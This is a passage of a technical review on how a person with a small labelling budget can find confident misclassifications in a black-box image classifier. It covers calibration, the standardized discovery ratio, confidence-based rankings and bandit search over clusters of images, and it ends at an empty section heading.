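# Search strategies for finding diverse high-confidence errors in image classifiers

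## The task: finding confident mistakes with few labels

A high-confidence error is a wrong prediction that an image classifier makes with high confidence. Researchers often call it an "unknown unknown". Since about 2011, a small line of research has studied how a person can find such errors in a large unlabelled collection by checking only a few dozen images. The problem is most pressing for people who use a classifier that someone else built, such as a physician with a diagnostic tool or a company that rents image recognition as a web service. They can give the classifier images and see its predictions, but they usually know little about its inner workings or training data.

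### Confidence and calibration

An image classifier assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network classifier computes a number for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. The network predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. If a cat-or-dog network computes a logit of 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", it predicts "cat" with a confidence of e² / (e² + e⁰), or about 88%.

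This arithmetic does not guarantee that 88% of such predictions are right. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) define calibration as agreement between confidence and accuracy at every level of confidence. For example, of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Networks of that time were poorly calibrated. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, they measured an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 16.5 percentage points, and the network tended to be overconfident.

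Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same number T before the softmax. The user fits T on labelled images held back from training, choosing the value that makes the true labels most probable. With T = 2, the logits in the cat example shrink to 1 and 0, and the confidence drops from 88% to 73%. On CIFAR-100, the gap fell to 1.3 points. The predicted label stays the same because dividing by a positive number doesn't change which logit is largest. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property. With two classes, the order of the images by confidence also stays the same, so a confident error keeps its place near the top of the list, though its confidence is lower.

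*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that newer image networks, unlike older ones, tend to be underconfident on images like those they were trained on, and that temperature scaling corrects this well. It cut the calibration error of one network, ConvNeXt, from 0.094 to 0.016. On heavily corrupted images, however, temperature scaling made the calibration of another network, EVA, worse. Someone who applies a bought classifier to unfamiliar images may well face the same problem.

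Even a perfectly calibrated classifier makes high-confidence errors, because calibration only describes average accuracy at each confidence level. Of every 100 predictions it makes with 90% confidence, ten are wrong on average. The confidence score doesn't show which ones, and they could all be images of the same kind, such as white dogs.

### Why nobody checks a confident error

*When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, a 2026 paper on calibration, reports that more confident predictions tend to be more accurate even before any correction. It is therefore natural to have people check the least confident ones. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models that moderate online content, tests this approach by sending the least confident items to a human reviewer and leaving the rest to software.

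When a system sends low-confidence predictions to a human reviewer, an error among them (a "known unknown") takes a little of the reviewer's time, but a high-confidence error passes through unreviewed. Maurer and Bennette argue in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* that high-confidence errors do the most damage because a rational user puts few safeguards around confident predictions.

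### The formal problem

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, defined the problem in the form that later papers kept. The classifier is a black box that returns only a label and a confidence for each image. The user chooses a critical class, which is a predicted label for which false positives are harmful, and a confidence threshold, which the founding papers set at 0.65. The pool is the set of unlabelled images that the classifier assigned to the critical class with confidence above the threshold. An oracle, in practice a person, gives the true label of an image on request, and a budget limits the number of requests. The search picks images one at a time and can use each answer to choose the next. The query set contains every image sent to the oracle so far, whether or not it was an error.

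A utility function scores the result. In the version by Lakkaraju and colleagues, each query scores 1 if the classifier got the image wrong and 0 if it didn't, minus the cost of the label times a constant. For images they set the cost to 1 and the constant to 0.2, so an error scored 0.8 and a correct prediction scored -0.2. When all labels cost the same and the budget is fixed, maximising this utility means finding as many errors as possible. Most of the later disagreement is about whether the number of errors is the right thing to maximise.

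The 0.65 threshold is lower than "high confidence" suggests. With two classes, confidence cannot fall below 0.5, so the threshold excludes only the least confident predictions. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020) object in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* that 30% of predictions made at 70% confidence should be wrong anyway, so a search can collect many such errors without revealing anything about the classifier.

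The task resembles active learning, in which a person labels selected images to train a better model. In active learning, the model changes as the labels come in, and the usual strategy is to label the images it is least sure of. Here the classifier is fixed, and the user wants to find its confident mistakes. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost complain in *Beat the Machine* that active-learning strategies "look exactly where we don't want to look".

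Estimating a classifier's accuracy is a separate task. A random sample works well for it but finds rare errors very slowly. Attenberg and colleagues give the example of a hate speech filter that is right 95% of the time on each class, when fewer than one web page in 1,000 contains hate speech. A checker would have to read about 20,000 randomly sampled pages to find one hateful page that the filter passed as harmless, and would see around 1,000 false alarms along the way. Conversely, a guided search concentrates on suspected errors, so the share of errors in its query set is not a valid estimate of the classifier's error rate.

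### Paying people to beat the machine

*Beat the Machine* also began the deliberate search for these errors. It appeared as a workshop paper in 2011 and a journal article in 2015. The workshop version used two classifiers that helped advertisers keep their ads off certain web pages, one flagging hate speech and the other adult content. The researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to submit addresses of pages that a classifier would get wrong.

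The researchers needed several attempts to get the payment right. At first, a worker earned one cent for every five addresses and up to 50 cents for each misclassified page, but had to wait minutes or hours for a human judge to confirm the mistake. The researchers then showed workers the classifier's decision immediately. Workers responded by submitting harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, which were easy to find, and some submitted random addresses and insisted that the classifier was wrong. In the final design, the researchers ran separate tasks for false positives and false negatives and made the bonus proportional to the classifier's confidence, with the full 50 cents paid for mistakes made at close to 100% confidence.

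Of the pages that workers submitted, 25% were errors of the adult-content classifier and 27% were errors of the hate-speech classifier. Human checkers found errors in 16% and 9%, respectively, of a random sample spread evenly over the range of confidence scores. A quarter of the workers' errors were pages that the classifier had rated harmless with 100% confidence. The comparison slightly favors the workers, since they saw the verdict before submitting and could choose from the whole web. Still, it shows that a number of confident errors exist and that untrained people can find them.

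Confident errors are harder to find in a fixed pool of images. In 2021, Google opened a contest inviting researchers and enthusiasts to pick images from its Open Images collection, under 24 target labels, that models would get confidently wrong, according to Android Police's *machine learning faces its toughest challenge yet discerning doughnuts from bagels* (2021). Participants still relied on intuition to choose images. Lakkaraju and colleagues wanted an algorithm to choose the images and a person only to label them.

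### What an algorithm has to assume

A search algorithm needs some regularity to exploit, and Lakkaraju and colleagues state two assumptions. The first is that errors cluster in certain parts of the feature space, where images are represented as vectors and dissimilar images are farther apart. The second is that the features available to the search can distinguish those parts from the rest.

Some evidence suggests that confident errors cluster. Attenberg and colleagues trained a new model only on the errors their workers had found, and it distinguished the offensive pages from the harmless ones fairly accurately, which would be unlikely if the errors were unrelated. Lakkaraju and colleagues grouped the items in four datasets by features and confidence, then shuffled the same items at random into groups of the same sizes. The entropy of the errors over the groups, which is high when errors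 are spread evenly, was 32–37% lower for the real groups than for the random ones. In three of the datasets, the researchers had removed a subgroup from the training data, which built in some clustering. The difference also appeared in the fourth, where they had not deliberately created a gap and a classifier trained on electronics reviews had to judge book reviews.

If either assumption fails, the labels a search has already collected don't help it find more errors. Suppose a pool of 2,000 images contains 100 errors, and no feature distinguishes them from the correct predictions. Each image has a 5% chance of being an error. After ten queries, the remaining images are still equally likely to be errors, so no choice of the next image is better than a random one. Any 50 queries find 2.5 errors on average. Lakkaraju and colleagues support this point with the "no free lunch" theorem, a general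 result of this kind about search algorithms. The argument doesn't account for confidence, however. If less confident predictions are wrong more often, querying them first finds more errors on average than random sampling, even when the errors share nothing else.

The second assumption is the more fragile one for images, because the search cannot use the classifier's internal features and needs features from another source. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, computed distances from raw pixel values after reducing the number of dimensions. These distances probably capture a photograph's overall colour better than the animal in it. White dogs that the classifier mistakes for cats would then share a cluster with white cats that it classifies correctly.

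### The cat-and-dog test set

These papers share one image test, Kaggle13, a set of 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs from a 2013 competition. The researchers use half for training and half for testing, and deliberately introduce a bias by leaving certain animals out of the training half. The papers differ in which animals they leave out and which class they call critical, but they all use the name Kaggle13.

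| Paper | Missing from training | Critical class | Errors in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakkaraju and colleagues | Black cats, and all dogs that are not black | Cat | Dogs called cats |
| Bansal and Weld | Black cats | Dog | Cats called dogs |
| Bennette and colleagues | Black cats | Cat | Dogs called cats |

In the original version, colour alone separates the classes, and a classifier that relies on it will call a white dog a cat. Lakkaraju and colleagues did not release their data, so Bansal and Weld rebuilt the set. They asked crowdworkers to rate the blackness of each animal from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as black. They removed only the black cats from training, so dogs of every colour remained and the bias is weaker. The colour bias also did not explain all of the classifier's errors. Bansal and Weld looked at the first five errors found by a bandit search, which treats clusters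 as options of unknown yield, and most were striped tabbies near a cage.

Bennette and colleagues also left out the black cats but made "cat" the critical class. This excludes the most obvious planted error, a black cat called a dog, from the pool. Their search found dogs with light fur or on a light background, which they trace to a training set whose cats were all light. Their network showed very little overconfidence on this data. It was also weak, classifying 81% of test images correctly, while the ConvNeXt that Hekler and colleagues tested reaches 86.2% with 1,000 classes to choose from. Error counts on Kaggle13 cannot be compared across these papers.

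### Three procedures called "greedy"

The word "greedy" is similarly confusing. Bansal and Weld use it for a baseline that always labels the remaining image with the lowest classifier confidence. This is lowest-confidence-first ranking, and its order is fixed before the first query because it doesn't depend on the oracle's answers.

Lakkaraju and colleagues list a "greedy" strategy among the rivals of their bandit search. In the standard sense of the term, such a strategy always returns to the cluster with the best yield so far. It does learn from the answers, but a lucky first draw can hold it in one cluster while better ones go untried. (They also call the algorithm that forms their clusters greedy, though it runs before the search begins.)

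Bansal and Weld's main algorithm is a coverage-greedy search. For every unlabelled image, it multiplies the estimated chance of an error by the utility that the error would add, then labels the image with the largest product. The utility measures how well the discovered errors cover the pool. Maurer and Bennette use the same kind of step with a different utility.

The three strategies can choose different images to label next. Suppose four labels in cluster A have revealed three errors, and four in cluster B have revealed one. Lowest-confidence-first ranking takes the image with the lowest remaining confidence, say 0.66, whichever cluster it is in. The greedy bandit draws another image from A. The coverage-greedy search may well choose one from B if most images in A are already close to the three known errors there and much of B is still far from any known error.

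## Ranking images by confidence, and how many errors to expect

Lowest-confidence-first ranking is one of three simple searches that don't use the oracle's answers. The other two are highest-confidence-first ranking and random sampling, which also ignores the confidence scores.

If the classifier is calibrated, an image at confidence *c* is wrong with probability 1 − *c*, so the expected number of errors is the sum of 1 − *c* over the images labeled. Take a pool of 2,000 images with confidences spread evenly from 0.65 to 1, and a budget of 50 labels. The average confidence is 0.825, so random sampling finds about 9 errors on average. Lowest-confidence-first ranking selects images between 0.65 and 0.66 and finds about 17. Highest-confidence-first ranking selects images above 0.99 and finds an average of 0.2, so about four in five searches find none. Highest-confidence-first ranking is therefore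 nearly useless for finding high-confidence errors unless the classifier is badly overconfident at the very top.

### DeepGini

When there are more than two classes, the confidence score leaves out how the classifier divides the remaining probability. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, proposed a score that uses all the class probabilities. They came from software testing, where the task is known as test prioritization: put unlabelled inputs in an order that brings the errors to the front. For class probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the score is

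1 − (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₙ²)

If someone drew two labels at random according to these probabilities, the score would be the chance that the two labels differ. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally probable. The person labels the images with the highest scores first. Feng and colleagues give an example with four images and three classes:

| Image | Class probabilities | Confidence | DeepGini score | Place in the order |
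|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 1 |
| A | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 2 |
| C | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 3 |
| B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.34 | 4 |

Lowest-confidence-first ranking would give the same order here, but it can differ from DeepGini. An image with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 scores 0.50, while one with 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225 scores 0.60 and comes earlier despite its higher confidence. With only two classes, as in a cat-and-dog pool, the two rankings are always the same, because the DeepGini score is 2*c*(1 − *c*), which falls as the confidence *c* rises from 0.5 to 1. Entropy, another common measure of how evenly the probabilities are divided, is almost equivalent to DeepGini, but Feng and colleagues preferred squares because they are easier to compute.

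Rankings by "neuron coverage" instead favour inputs that activate more of the network's units. On handwritten digits, with a small network, LeNet-5, DeepGini scored 0.984 on a scale where 1 means that every error comes before every correct prediction. The best neuron-coverage ranking scored 0.658, and some did worse than a random order. These results showed that output probabilities are a good guide to errors in general, but not that they help with confident errors, which DeepGini puts near the end of the list.

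Software testing researchers have since raised this complaint. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, write that a confidence ranking may place high-confidence errors late and use the budget on uncertain images that the classifier got right. Their ranking compares the final network's probabilities with those of versions saved during training, and favours images on which the versions disagree. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, add that a ranking by ambiguity between classes can miss an unusual image with a confident prediction. They combine ambiguity with a measure of how unusual the image is for its predicted class, and their ranking came first in 14 of 18 comparisons with 23 others. Both papers measure how early a ranking finds errors of every kind, so the gains could come entirely from errors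 on uncertain images. Both methods also need material that the user of a bought classifier rarely has, such as saved training versions or the training images.

### Errors that the confidence scores predict

The user may learn little from a long list of errors on low-confidence images. In the example above, the confidence scores predict about 17 errors among the 50 least confident images, so finding 17 would only confirm that the classifier is calibrated in that range.

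Maurer and Bennette object to giving every error above a fixed confidence threshold the same value. They reason that a rational user already expects mistakes at the rate the model's confidence implies, and that the harm comes from mistakes beyond that rate.

The argument is right about the number of errors, but expected errors can still be informative. If all 17 are images of white dogs, the user learns that the errors have a feature in common, which no confidence score could show.

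The lowest-confidence images can also be those on which the classifier is most overconfident. Maurer and Bennette plotted the gap between confidence and accuracy for four classifiers. For two that classified sentences about films, the gap was widest just above 0.65, where lowest-confidence-first ranking begins. For the cat-and-dog classifier and one that judged product reviews, overconfidence was most common at much higher confidence, and a lowest-confidence-first search with a small budget never gets that far. A user with no labels can't tell in advance which case applies.

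### The standardized discovery ratio

To separate surprising errors from expected ones, Maurer and Bennette introduced the standardized discovery ratio (SDR). They modelled it on the standardized mortality ratio in medical statistics, which compares the deaths in a group of patients with the number that the patients' initial risks predict. For a query set,

SDR = (errors found) / (sum of 1 − *c* over the queried images)

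Fifty images at confidence 0.70 should yield 50 × 0.30 = 15 errors, so a search that finds 15 has an SDR of 1. Fifty images at 0.95 should yield 2.5 errors, so a search that finds 5 has an SDR of 2, even though it finds only a third as many errors as the first search. In the calibrated pool of 2,000 images, random sampling, lowest-confidence-first and highest-confidence-first all have an expected SDR of 1, although they find about 9, 17 and 0.2 errors respectively. Consistent with this, lowest-confidence-first ranking was among the searches that found the most errors in the experiments of Bennette and colleagues, but its SDR was near 1 on two of three datasets.

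One weakness of the SDR is that its maximum rises with confidence, so a search that samples more confident images can get a much higher score. If all 50 sampled images are errors, the SDR is 3.3 at a confidence of 0.70 and 20 at 0.95.

The SDR is also noisy when the expected number of errors is small. Suppose the classifier is perfectly calibrated, its errors are independent, and a sample contains 50 images. At a confidence of 0.95, an SDR of 2 takes five errors, and at least that many occur by chance about 10% of the time. At 0.99, the expected number of errors is 0.5, so a single error gives an SDR of 2, and at least one occurs in about 40% of samples. At 0.70, an SDR of 2 takes 30 errors, and the chance of at least that many is about one in 100,000. The same ratio can therefore be strong evidence or almost none. Bennette and colleagues averaged over 1,000 simulated searches, which removes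 most of the noise, but a user with one pool and one budget has to look at the observed and expected error counts as well as their ratio.

### When a high ratio proves overconfidence

Bennette and colleagues prove that if the expected SDR of a random sample is above 1, the classifier is overconfident, meaning that its accuracy is lower than its confidence at some confidence level. They argue by contradiction. Suppose accuracy is at least as high as confidence at every level. An image at confidence *c* is then wrong with probability at most 1 − *c*. The expected number of errors in the sample is therefore at most the sum of the 1 − *c* terms, which is the denominator of the SDR, so the expected SDR can't be above 1.

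Figures in *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) illustrate the theorem. A ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, had an average confidence of 0.981 on 1,000 images held back from training. Those scores predict 19 errors, but the network made 76, which gives an SDR of 4 without any search. Such overconfidence would raise the SDR of every search, so Bennette and colleagues first applied temperature scaling to their classifiers. Scaling did not fully correct the problem when the pool differed from the images used for scaling. On photographs of faces that they had converted to grey, random sampling still had an SDR of nearly 2. A search's SDR therefore means little without the SDR of a random sample from the same pool for comparison.

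The converse of the theorem is false. Suppose half the pool has confidence 0.90 and accuracy 0.85, and the other half has confidence 0.70 and accuracy 0.80. The scores predict 20 errors in a random sample of 100, but the classifier makes 17.5 on average, so the SDR is below 1 even though the classifier is overconfident on half the pool.

The theorem also doesn't apply to images chosen by a search. The proof needs each queried image to be wrong as often as a typical image at its confidence level, but a search picks images because they seem more likely to be wrong. For example, a classifier might call 1,000 images "cat" with confidence 0.90 when exactly 100 of them are dogs, all in a group of 200 pictures of pale animals. A search that discovers this group and labels 50 of its images finds about 25 errors, where the confidence scores predict 5. Its SDR is 5, even though the classifier is calibrated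 over the whole pool.

Bennette and colleagues concede that a search "almost certainly" violates the theorem's sampling assumption, but say that an SDR above 1 still suggests overconfidence. In the example, they are right about one group, pale animals, on which the classifier is badly overconfident. To confirm such a suspicion, the user can describe the group and label a new random sample from it. The theorem then applies within the group, because the new images don't depend on which errors the search happened to find.

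### How well confidence ranks errors

The usual measure of such a ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen error looks more suspect than a randomly chosen correct prediction. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC covers all errors, whatever their confidence. In careful evaluations of this kind, more elaborate scores have rarely done better than plain confidence, according to the review of earlier work in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026).

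Gogulapati tested distance in feature space, a popular addition to confidence. The network turns each image into 512 numbers before its final layer, and the distance score measures how far these lie from the average for correctly classified images of the predicted class. On 10,000 test images, of which the network misclassified 708, confidence alone had an AUROC of 0.923 and distance alone 0.822. A logistic regression that combined confidence, entropy and distance reached 0.881, so it ranked images less well than confidence alone.

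In the same experiment, the 5,000 images ranked most reliable included 8 errors under entropy, 48 under distance and 34 under the combined score. At least 26 of those 34 must have come from the half that entropy ranked less reliable, so adding distance had moved uncertain errors into the more reliable half. Entropy is clearly the best choice for someone who wants to accept half the predictions unchecked. But the 8 errors it leaves are the ones a search for confident errors needs to find, and labeling images from most to least uncertain by entropy would reach them only after 5,000 labels. The counts don't show whether distance made any of the 8 easier to find.

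Gogulapati offers some untested explanations. High-confidence images differ very little in confidence, so even a small amount of noise from the distance score can reorder them. The regression is also fitted to estimate error probabilities accurately, rather than to rank images well. The experiment used one training run, one dataset and a deliberately simple distance score, so it is a reason to combine scores carefully but doesn't rule out better combinations.

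Shin and Kim (2026) designed a more careful combination in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*. They start from the fact that confidence compresses the whole feature vector into one number. In the network ViT-B/16, which has 768 features, a small change to an image's features has almost no effect on confidence unless part of it lies along one particular direction. Some of the other 767 directions might contain signs of an error that confidence misses.

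Shin and Kim found that ordinary feature distances mostly repeat what confidence already measures, because the largest variations in the features are the ones that separate the classes. Their method, CANARY, removes them first:

1. Find the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most, and discard them. In ViT-B/16 this leaves 256 dimensions.
2. In what remains, measure the distance from the new image to its 100th-nearest neighbour among correctly classified training images of the predicted class.
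3. Convert confidence and distance to a common scale from 0 to 1 by comparing them with those of correctly classified validation images. Call the results *m* for confidence and *r* for typicality. An *r* of 0.01 means that only 1% of those images are farther from their neighbours.
4. Compute *w* ln *m* + (1 − *w*) ln *r*, where the weight *w* comes from validation images. The lower the result, the more suspect the prediction.

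The weight determines how far an image with unusual features can drop in the ranking. For ViT-B/16, the chosen weight is 0.95, and an image with high confidence (*m* = 0.9) and very unusual features (*r* = 0.01) ranks level with an image of average typicality and *m* = 0.73. For EfficientNet-B4, whose confidence ranks errors less well, the weight is 0.70, and the same image ranks level with an image of average typicality and *m* = 0.17.

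Shin and Kim tested five networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They ran each network on 77 altered or unusual test sets, for a total of 385 comparisons. CANARY's AUROC matched or exceeded that of confidence in 379 comparisons, and its largest loss was 0.0002. The gains were also small. Average AUROC rose from 0.8537 to 0.8545 for ViT-B/16 and from 0.8318 to 0.8406 for EfficientNet-B4. The largest gain on natural images was 0.028, for EfficientNet-B4 on artistic renditions of the ImageNet classes. In general, the method helped most where confidence alone performed poorly.

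The same tests show that confidence can be a poor guide to errors. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that are hard for classifiers, the AUROC of confidence was 0.684 for ViT-B/16, compared with 0.878 on ordinary ImageNet photographs. For ResNet-50, an older network, it was 0.554, barely better than chance. CANARY raised these figures by less than 0.003.

The paper's two measures cover all errors, not only the "silent, confident failures" in its subtitle. The main one, the excess area under the risk–coverage curve, penalises an error more heavily when the score being tested rates the prediction as more reliable. By that measure, CANARY matched or beat confidence in 382 of the 385 comparisons. Neither measure gives the number of errors found above a set confidence, so the results don't establish how many high-confidence errors a person with 50 labels would find. Shin and Kim also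 acknowledge that the method can't detect a misclassified image that looks entirely typical of the wrong class, because its features contain no sign of the error. The method needs the network's features and training images, so it can't be used on a black-box classifier.

Some confident errors involve images that belong to none of the classifier's classes, such as a handwritten digit given to a network that knows only animals and vehicles. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) paired confidence with separate scores designed to detect such foreign images. This helped considerably when the foreign images were very different from the training data, but only marginally when they were similar. The evaluation combines foreign images with ordinary errors at every confidence level, so it too does not show how many of the confident errors a second score would catch.

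## Bandit search over clusters of images

None of the rankings so far change in response to the oracle's answers. Lakkaraju and colleagues (AAAI, February 2017) built a search that adapts to them. It sorts the pool into clusters of similar images, labels one image from each, and then tends to return to the clusters that produce errors. A method called Descriptive Space Partitioning forms the clusters, and a rule called Bandit for Unknown Unknowns (UUB) chooses which cluster to search next.

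### Sorting the pool

The clustering assumes that if two images have similar features and receive the same label with similar confidence, the classifier probably handled them in a similar way. If one is misclassified, the other is therefore likely to be misclassified too. Lakkaraju and colleagues warn that this assumption can fail, because nobody can see which features a black-box classifier relies on.

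Every cluster has a description, a short list of conditions that all its images meet. For the cat-and-dog photographs, the features were super-pixels (small patches of similar pixels), each recorded as present or absent, so a description could require one patch to be present and another absent. A standard algorithm for finding frequent combinations of features generates candidate descriptions, and the method selects a set of them that covers the whole pool.

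Each candidate has a cost with five terms:

1. The distance of its images from the centre of the cluster in feature space.
2. Their distance from the centres of the other candidates, which counts as a saving.
3. The difference between their confidence scores and the cluster's average confidence.
4. The difference between their confidence scores and the averages of the other candidates, also a saving.
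5. The number of conditions in the description.

The clustering objective therefore favors clusters that are compact, far from the others, uniform in confidence and easy to describe. Five weights set the relative importance of the objective's terms. The researchers tuned them on 5% of the images that the classifier had assigned to the critical class.

Finding the set of clusters that covers every image with the lowest total weight is a weighted set cover problem. This problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all large cases efficiently. The method instead selects clusters greedily, each time choosing the candidate that covers the most uncovered images per unit of weight. Suppose a pool has ten images and three candidates, each with a weight of 2. P covers six images, R covers the other four, and Q covers three of P's images and two of R's. The method selects P first. Q would then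 add two images and R would add four, so the method selects R, which covers the remaining images, and stops. If an image fits several selected descriptions, the method assigns it to the cluster with the nearest centre.

The total cost of a greedy cover is at most about ln *N* times the minimum, where *N* is the number of images. This guarantee is loose, since the factor is 7.6 for a pool of 2,000. It also requires every cost to be positive, so the two savings must not outweigh the other terms. The guarantee limits only the cost of the clusters, and errors may still be scattered evenly across a low-cost set.

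### Choosing the next cluster

The selection rule treats the clusters as a multi-armed bandit, a problem named after a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts. Each cluster is one machine, or "arm". A query draws a random image from the chosen cluster, and the reward is the utility from the first section, 0.8 for an error and −0.2 for a correct prediction. The search begins with one draw from every cluster. After that, it always chooses the cluster with the highest value of

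mean reward + √(2 ln *n* / *n*ᵢ)

where *n*ᵢ is the number of labels spent on cluster *i* and *n* is the number spent on all clusters. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, and it shrinks as a cluster collects labels. This is the form of a standard algorithm called UCB, for "upper confidence bound". UUB changes how it counts past labels.

Suppose labeling 12 images from cluster A has revealed nine errors, and labeling two from cluster B has revealed none. A has a mean reward of 0.55 and a bonus of 0.66, for a total of 1.21. B has a mean of −0.20 and a bonus of 1.62, for a total of 1.42, so the search draws from B next. If the classifier is also correct on the third image from B, B's total falls to 1.14, A's rises to 1.22, and the search returns to A.

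### Clusters that run out

Ordinary UCB assumes that an arm's expected reward never changes. A search over a pool labels each image only once, so each draw can change the error rate among the images that remain. If a cluster of 20 images contains ten errors and the first ten draws find eight of them, the estimated error rate is 80%, but only two of the ten remaining images are errors.

Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, analysed a version of UCB for rewards that change. Discounted UCB multiplies the weight of every past reward by a constant γ, between 0 and 1, at each step, so old results gradually stop counting. They had in mind abrupt changes at unknown times, such as a radio channel becoming busy. A cluster of images only changes when the search draws from it. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore replaced the constant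 with a weight that depends on the draws:

weight of a past answer = (images left in the cluster now) / (images left just after that answer)

In a cluster of 20 images, for example, 15 remain after the search receives its fifth answer. Once the search has drawn ten images, ten remain, and the fifth answer has a weight of 10/15, or about 0.67. The paper's text inverts this ratio, but its formula matches the calculation here. The weight stays at 0.67 if the search makes its next 30 queries in other clusters. UUB replaces the mean reward with a weighted mean, and *n*ᵢ with the sum of the weights in the cluster.

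The case for the weighted mean is weaker than it looks, because the search draws at random within a cluster, so late answers are no more informative about the remaining images than early ones. If eight of the first ten labels in a cluster of 20 are errors, the natural estimate is that eight of the other ten are too, which is the same 80% as the plain mean. In the earlier example, the plain mean was wrong because the first ten draws contained unusually many errors, and giving more weight to recent answers doesn't correct for that.

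The effect on the bonus makes more sense. After ten draws from a cluster of 20, the weights add up to about 7.2, so the bonus is nearly a fifth larger than it would be if all ten labels had full weight. When few images remain, their error rate can easily differ from the sample's, so the estimate should be treated as less certain. Lakkaraju and colleagues did not test the two effects separately.

### Testing the clusters and the bandit

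Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the clusters with the entropy measure from the first section. The entropy is the sum of −*s* log₂ *s* over all clusters, where *s* is a cluster's share of all the errors. Forty errors divided equally among four clusters have an entropy of 2 bits. If one cluster has 28 of them and the others have four each, the entropy is 1.36 bits, or 32% lower.

That is the lower end of the 32–37% reduction mentioned there. The comparison had to keep the cluster sizes the same, because a large cluster contains many errors even when its error rate is ordinary. The method also had lower entropy on all four datasets than *k*-means, a common clustering algorithm, whether *k*-means used features, confidence or both. *K*-means did much worse with only one of the two, which suggests that confidence and features each help to locate errors.

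They tested the selection rule by its cumulative regret. This is the difference between the total reward of a policy that always draws from the cluster with the highest expected reward and the total reward of the search, so lower is better. Every rule worked with the same clusters:

- Random selection ignores past rewards.
- Greedy selection always takes the cluster with the best results so far.
- Epsilon-greedy selection does the same, except that it occasionally picks a cluster at random.
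- UCB adds the uncertainty bonus. The researchers also included a variant for slowly changing rewards.
- Discounted UCB reduces the weight of old rewards, with γ set to 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. A related rule, sliding-window UCB, uses only the most recent ones.

UUB had the lowest regret on the cat-and-dog images and on two sets of film sentences, but discounted UCB with γ = 0.5 did slightly better on the Amazon reviews. On the images, ordinary UCB and its slow-change variant had higher regret than UUB and discounted UCB. Lakkaraju and colleagues take this as evidence that a search needs to account for changing clusters.

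The success of discounted UCB is puzzling, though. With γ = 0.5, every query halves the weight of all earlier answers from every cluster. Under the formula as printed, when there are five or more clusters, the least recently queried one gets a bonus too large for any difference in mean reward to outweigh. If the implementation followed this formula, the rule that beat UUB on the Amazon reviews visited the clusters in turn without using the oracle's answers.

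The image experiment also favoured the search in several ways. The classifier was a decision tree working on super-pixels, and the clustering used the same super-pixels, so the search had the features that mattered to the classifier. Someone using a bought neural network lacks this advantage. The budget was 20% of the pool, which would be 400 labels in a pool of 2,000. Bansal and Weld object to measuring searches by regret because every search has the same regret once it has labelled the entire pool. This matters less at 20%, but it makes a regret figure hard to interpret without the budget.

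### Returning to the same kind of error

UUB earns the same reward for finding the tenth misclassified white dog as for the first. Suppose cluster A has 100 images and 60 errors, and cluster B has 100 images and 30 errors of a different kind. Labeling 50 images from A would find about 30 errors, while labeling 25 from each cluster would find about 22. The first plan earns more reward, but the user probably learns more from the second because it reveals both kinds of error.

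The striped tabbies near a cage, described in the first section, are an example of this in real photographs. Bansal and Weld took the example from images selected by the optimal bandit policy, which draws from the cluster with the highest density of errors. Better estimates of the error rates would not have produced more variety, because the reward itself causes the repetition.

UUB's bonus counters the repetition by sending the search to neglected clusters, and the search also has to move on when a productive cluster runs out of images. In the cat-and-dog experiment, it often drew from a small cluster of white chihuahuas until none were left. Smaller clusters would run out sooner, but there would be more of them, and the first round uses one label per cluster. With 40 clusters and 50 labels, only ten labels remain for acting on the first round's results.

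The more direct remedy is to make repeated finds worth less. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest this as an extension, for example when engineers already know about a problem. *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery* (2022) develops the idea for searches such as drug discovery, with a utility that grows more slowly as discoveries of the same class accumulate. If the value of each kind of error were the square root of the number found, ten errors of one kind would be worth 3.2, and five each of two kinds would be worth 4.5 in total. This requires a way to tell which errors are of the same kind. The oracle only reports "dog", not "white dog", so the clusters would have to stand in for kinds.

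With such a utility, the expected reward from a cluster falls as the search finds errors there. *Rotting Bandits* (2017) studies problems in which an arm's expected reward depends on how often the player has already chosen it. *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* (2018) notes that if the player knows all the expected rewards, the best policy is to choose the arm with the highest one at each step, so the difficulty is in estimating them. The theory treats the arms separately, but an error in one cluster of images may also make a similar error in a neighbouring cluster less informative.

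### Weak clusters and small budgets

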